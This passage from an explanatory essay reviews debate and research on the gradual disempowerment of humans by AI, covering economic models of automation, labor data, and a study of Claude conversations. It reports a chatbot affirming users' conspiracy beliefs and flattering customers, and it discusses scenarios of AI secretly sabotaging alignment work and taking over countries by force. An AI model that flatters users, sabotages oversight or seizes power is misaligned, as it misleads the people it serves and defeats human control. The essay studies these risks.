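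Davidson considered this a serious risk, but distinct from the disempowerment of everybody. He could not see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power if alignment were solved. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who would be few enough to negotiate with one another, much as Shulman had argued against Critch. Davidson guessed, without offering a calculation, that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment was a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

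Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership depends on the state to enforce it. Davidson answered that this is already completely true. A further reply, posted on Kulveit's behalf, argued that losing property would be more dangerous if nobody could earn wages. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioners' position.

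Davidson's notes contain one suggestion for reducing this dependence. The state could give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income of their own, and the government would not have to decide every year whether to keep paying them. It could still confiscate the capital, but taking people's property may be politically harder than cutting a benefit.

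Kulveit also doubted that investors could easily keep their share of such a fast-changing economy. The paper mentions the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The reply on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada at that time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If these companies later sell shares to the public, earlier investors may already have made much of the gain.

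Another commenter pointed out that such restrictions apply at least as much to AI systems as to people. The restrictions could explain why some people would get much richer than others, but not why AI would get richer than people. Davidson's argument is stronger on the narrow question of who will own the wealth, although ownership is only useful to people who can control what they own.

### Kings, presidents and formal power

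Kulveit's strongest reply was that human owners and leaders could keep their titles while losing any real say. His example was the British tax authority, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. He traced its origins to officials who collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but he no longer has either power.

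He added that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that AI built for an institution would serve the institution too. If the US government's AI served the state as a whole, officials would end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

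Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. He and Kulveit disagreed partly about what "alignment" means. Kulveit called an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, and he thought gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems. He agreed that it would not happen if alignment meant carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. Davidson thought that even Kulveit's weaker standard would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than power-seeking AI.

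Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. By analogy, the commenter argued, AI would take over some countries by force and the rest would then surrender, which is close to the standard story of an AI takeover. The commenter conceded that persuasion had also played a part, since aristocrats read witty critics such as Voltaire and sometimes came to agree with them. But few royalists could write as well as Voltaire, whereas people who wanted to keep humans in charge could use AI to make their case as entertainingly as the other side.

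The history of the monarchy supports Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power behind it, but the monarchs' power went to other people, who wanted it and in some cases fought for it. To show that every human could lose power, Kulveit and his co-authors need to explain why leaders would give it to machines.

One co-author suggested such a reason in the same discussion. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Leaders who took this deal would gain an advantage over those who refused, so even those who cared about the distant future might have to take it to survive until then. Nobody in this scenario is deceived, and the AI does exactly what the leader agreed to.

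Duvenaud considers the main open question to be whether leaders could agree to refuse such deals. He asks whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Small states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate a settlement. But the diplomats might instead race to make threats they cannot take back, and states with weaker AI might reject a complicated treaty because they feared being cheated. Duvenaud says he is not certain of the answer.

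He also offers an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have loyal human representatives. The representatives can't build wealth as fast as people with no monkeys to look after, so they gradually lose influence. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and the monkeys then spend what they have on rent. The analogy works only if looking after the monkeys heavily burdens their representatives. Christiano had disputed the equivalent assumption in his debate with Critch.

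### Can a slow problem wait?

Davidson also argued that work on gradual disempowerment is less urgent than work on AI takeovers or coups, which might become obvious only when it is too late to resist. People will have time to study gradual disempowerment as it develops, and much better AI to help them.

He also suspected that the scenario requires an unstable level of alignment, in which AI systems do not seek power but still serve people slightly badly for years. In that time, companies could put millions of AI systems to work on fixing this. Reasonably well-aligned systems would probably make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If the systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one, power-seeking AI. Davidson conceded that a milder failure might persist if it proved hard enough to fix.

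The paper gives reasons to doubt that people would respond in time. Relative disempowerment looks like prosperity, and by the time it harms people, they may have lost the wages and political influence they would need to resist it. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, wages would be a poor warning sign, because they would be highest shortly before the damage began.

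Truthful advisers would help with this, but only if people wanted to listen to them. One reply to Davidson asked why political leaders, who can already choose their advisers, so often listen to bad ones. Davidson relied on the same weakness when he tried to construct the best case for the paper with alignment solved. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell systems that flatter their customers, because the truth makes the companies look bad and customers dislike it. Governments prefer AI that justifies their competition with other countries. People who do use truthful systems issue warnings, but everyone else takes the warnings as personal attacks.

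Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though he still considered it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Developers could also keep truthful models for their own use, which their employees would have strong reasons to want.

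## Testing the argument: models of automating firms and evidence from work

Critch and Christiano disagreed largely over whether firms would knowingly compete their way into an outcome that all their owners disliked. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a mathematical example in which they would. The AI in their model does exactly the work its owner assigns, so the result does not depend on misaligned software.

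### A trap that every firm can see

The model has *N* identical firms selling the same product. Each firm has tasks that people do for a wage *w* and that AI could do at a lower cost *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The worker who did the task recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

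*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in lost sales. The firms share this loss equally, because they all sell at the same price. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales. If automation involves no other costs, the firm automates whenever *s* > *ℓ*/*N*, while firms acting together would automate only if *s* > *ℓ*.

Suppose four firms each pay workers $100 per task, and AI can do the same task for $40. Workers spend 80% of their wages on the industry's product and find no other income once laid off. Automating one task saves a firm $60 and costs the industry $80 in sales. The firm bears only $20 of that loss, so it comes out $40 ahead. But if all four firms automate a task, each saves $60 and loses $80 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off than if none had automated. A firm that held back while the other three automated would do even worse, because it would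 lose $60 in sales and save nothing.

More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the full $80 and keep its workers. With two firms, each bears $40 and automates, and with ten firms, each bears $8.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also allow for the cost of fitting AI into a firm, which rises with each task automated. In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% of the wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. With a wage of $100, automating a task saves $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35, so some automation benefits the firms as a group. If the cost of fitting AI to a task rises from zero for the first task to $100 for the last, seven firms would earn most by each automating 35% of their tasks, but in competition each automates 65%.

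The firms could promise each other to hold back, but each would still gain by breaking the promise. A firm's rivals cannot easily observe how much of its work it has automated, and by the time they find out, the firm may be unable to reverse the change. An agreement among only some of the firms would not be enough either. If six of the seven firms acted as one, they would still automate 40% of their tasks because they would ignore the harm to the seventh, and the seventh would automate 65%. Allowing the firms to talk would not help in this model, whereas Critch partly blamed antitrust law for a similar bargaining failure between his boards.

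In the seven-firm example, a tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose, would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms together. A tax on profits would not change how much they automate, because it reduces the gain from every choice in the same proportion. A universal basic income would not change it either, because people receive it whether or not a firm automates. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI and redistributing the money. In this model, whether such a tax slows automation or only softens its effects depends on how it is designed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas admit that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

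The model supports Critch's claim that obedient software does not prevent destructive competition, but it does not lead to the outcome he describes. Its firms have human owners who collect the profits, and at worst workers and owners both end up poorer. The trap also depends on firms needing human customers. In Critch's production web, automated companies sell to each other, so the loss of human spending would no longer hurt them.

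The result also depends on what owners do with the money they save. In the basic model, they spend none of it on the industry's product. In the seven-firm example, the problem would disappear if they spent half their profits on that product, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners spend enough to offset the loss in practice. They add that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But owners also spend and invest in other industries, which would offset some of that loss. If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way, and they suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the problem.

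### Gradual and sudden exits from work

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how people would leave the workforce as AI improves. It separates competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefits of size.

In the main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's weaker skill holds it back, so either worker alone has an overall competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. A human team can therefore outperform an AI whose overall competence is higher than that of any team member.

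AI replaces people gradually when both work in the same firms. In one run of the model, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and its skill at both coding and writing rises from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm replaces its human coders and writers as AI improves, and has none left when AI's skill reaches about 3.3.

In another run, people work in human-only firms. AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper than human-only firms. Then the human-only firms vanish, and all twelve people lose their jobs at once.

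Whether the change is gradual or sudden depends on how well teams of people and AI work together. If a mixed team produces more than the average of an all-human team and an all-AI team, firms combine the two and adjust the proportions slowly. If it produces less, people and AI work in separate firms, and one kind of firm can suddenly replace the other. Better AI coordination can move an economy from gradual to sudden change.

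This weakens Davidson's argument that people will have time to study a slow problem as it develops. In the sudden case, employment figures would give no warning. Wages might, because in a version with one type of worker they fall before the jobs disappear, towards the lowest level people will accept. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages instead rise and then collapse.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results are consequences of their assumptions, not forecasts. Their model cannot produce the layoff trap, because in it customers' demand does not depend on wages and competition always maximizes total benefit. Neither model includes politics, so neither can show whether people who lose their jobs also lose control of the state.

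### Chatbot users and office supervisors

The largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.5 million individual conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on Kulveit's paper, and the other two were at Anthropic.

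To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. A smaller model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three dangers: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would leave moral judgments to the chatbot, and that the user would let it make or carry out personal decisions. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale.

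Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that they really were the targets of a conspiracy. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

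Sharma and colleagues measured a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues predicted. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, or if their judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. A millionaire who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory would count, but an accountant who loses her job to AI, understands why and votes accordingly would not, even though she has lost some of the economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about. Low rates in chatbot conversations therefore do little to refute the structural claim, and high rates would not have proved it.

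In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual. This fits Davidson's scenario of companies selling AI that flatters its customers, though people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

Evidence from workplaces is less dramatic. For *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT group studied more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) reported that workers in the AI projects they examined spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The projects did not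 consistently raise or lower the skills jobs required.

So people at these companies took on a different role, and they could still have a real say if they understood what the systems were doing and had the time and authority to overrule them. The same report cites an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Critch's boards lost control similarly, by giving up check-ins that slowed them down. The MIT interviews cannot show whether this is happening, because they cover early experiments with older systems.

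### What pay and job figures can show

If AI were replacing people across the economy, the share of income that goes to workers should fall. In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country.

The figure of one half and the labor share of about 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' paper measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten percentage points. The first leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which labor-share estimates often include. It is also a share of *gross* income, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. If that cost is a sixth of the total, roughly the recent US figure, then half of gross income is 60% of what remains. This difference in definition alone could account for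 the whole gap.

Labor's share of income is lower than it was in the 1970s, but most of the decline happened before chatbots existed, and many things besides automation affect it, including company profits, rents and interest rates. A data center construction boom can lower it without replacing any workers, because the equipment wears out quickly and the cost of replacing it counts as part of gross income.

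Job figures have a similar problem. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7% to 19%, mainly through reduced hiring, while senior employment held steady or rose. This is what we would expect if AI were taking over beginners' work.

But the timing also points to other causes. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the eventual 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, are more likely explanations than automation.

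This is good evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but weaker evidence about the later part. Firms may also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, which is one of the reasons for replacement that Kulveit and colleagues give. Distinguishing that motive from a response to higher interest rates would require data on individual firms' decisions, which national totals do not contain.

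### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the people who would fight back. He says all the feedback loops in their scenario reinforce the danger. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better organized, because many will be skilled professionals. Jedlička's term "social singularity" means a social upheaval that people start because they expect a breakthrough in AI, and that may delay or prevent it.

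Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that they give organized conflict little attention. He concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt begins.

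Recent American politics offers an early test. Polls have repeatedly found more Americans worried than excited about AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit its use, and Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry and advocates of stricter rules both set up campaign groups.

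All this favors Jedlička, because the public is not passive and the industry has organized opponents. But he admits that the protests so far are too small to stop AI from spreading, and the industry's campaign groups are an example of the corporate influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect. Present-day politics is an even weaker test of their long-run claim, which is that resistance will become much harder once voters no longer earn wages, pay taxes and staff the government, because American voters still do these things.

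### AI-run corporations with human owners

To regulate automated firms, people first have to know which AI did what. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this is difficult because AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI would run but identifiable people would have to own. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued.

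Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would not recognize any action taken without it. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. Investigators could then trace a harmful action to an A-corp and its owner. Courts could also fine the A-corp itself. Its AI managers would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the fines would give them a reason to obey the law.

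This would help regulators keep track of automated companies, which they fail to do in Critch's story. But an A-corp also closely resembles a member of the production web. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organized A-corps to run out of money, and the survivors to pursue goals that generally match those of their AI managers, which may differ from the owner's. An owner could then take the profits and close the company. If the company performed well, though, the owner might prefer to let the AI use some of its assets for the AI's own purposes, as a kind of salary. This might be a reason for owners to give their AI systems property, though Davidson saw none.

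Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that AI will take over much of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the gains may go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. People would still have the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

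The reply is convincing on inequality, since a government can tax a registered company more easily than many anonymous programs. But on political power, it assumes that governments will keep answering to voters even when they no longer need those voters' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues dispute this assumption.
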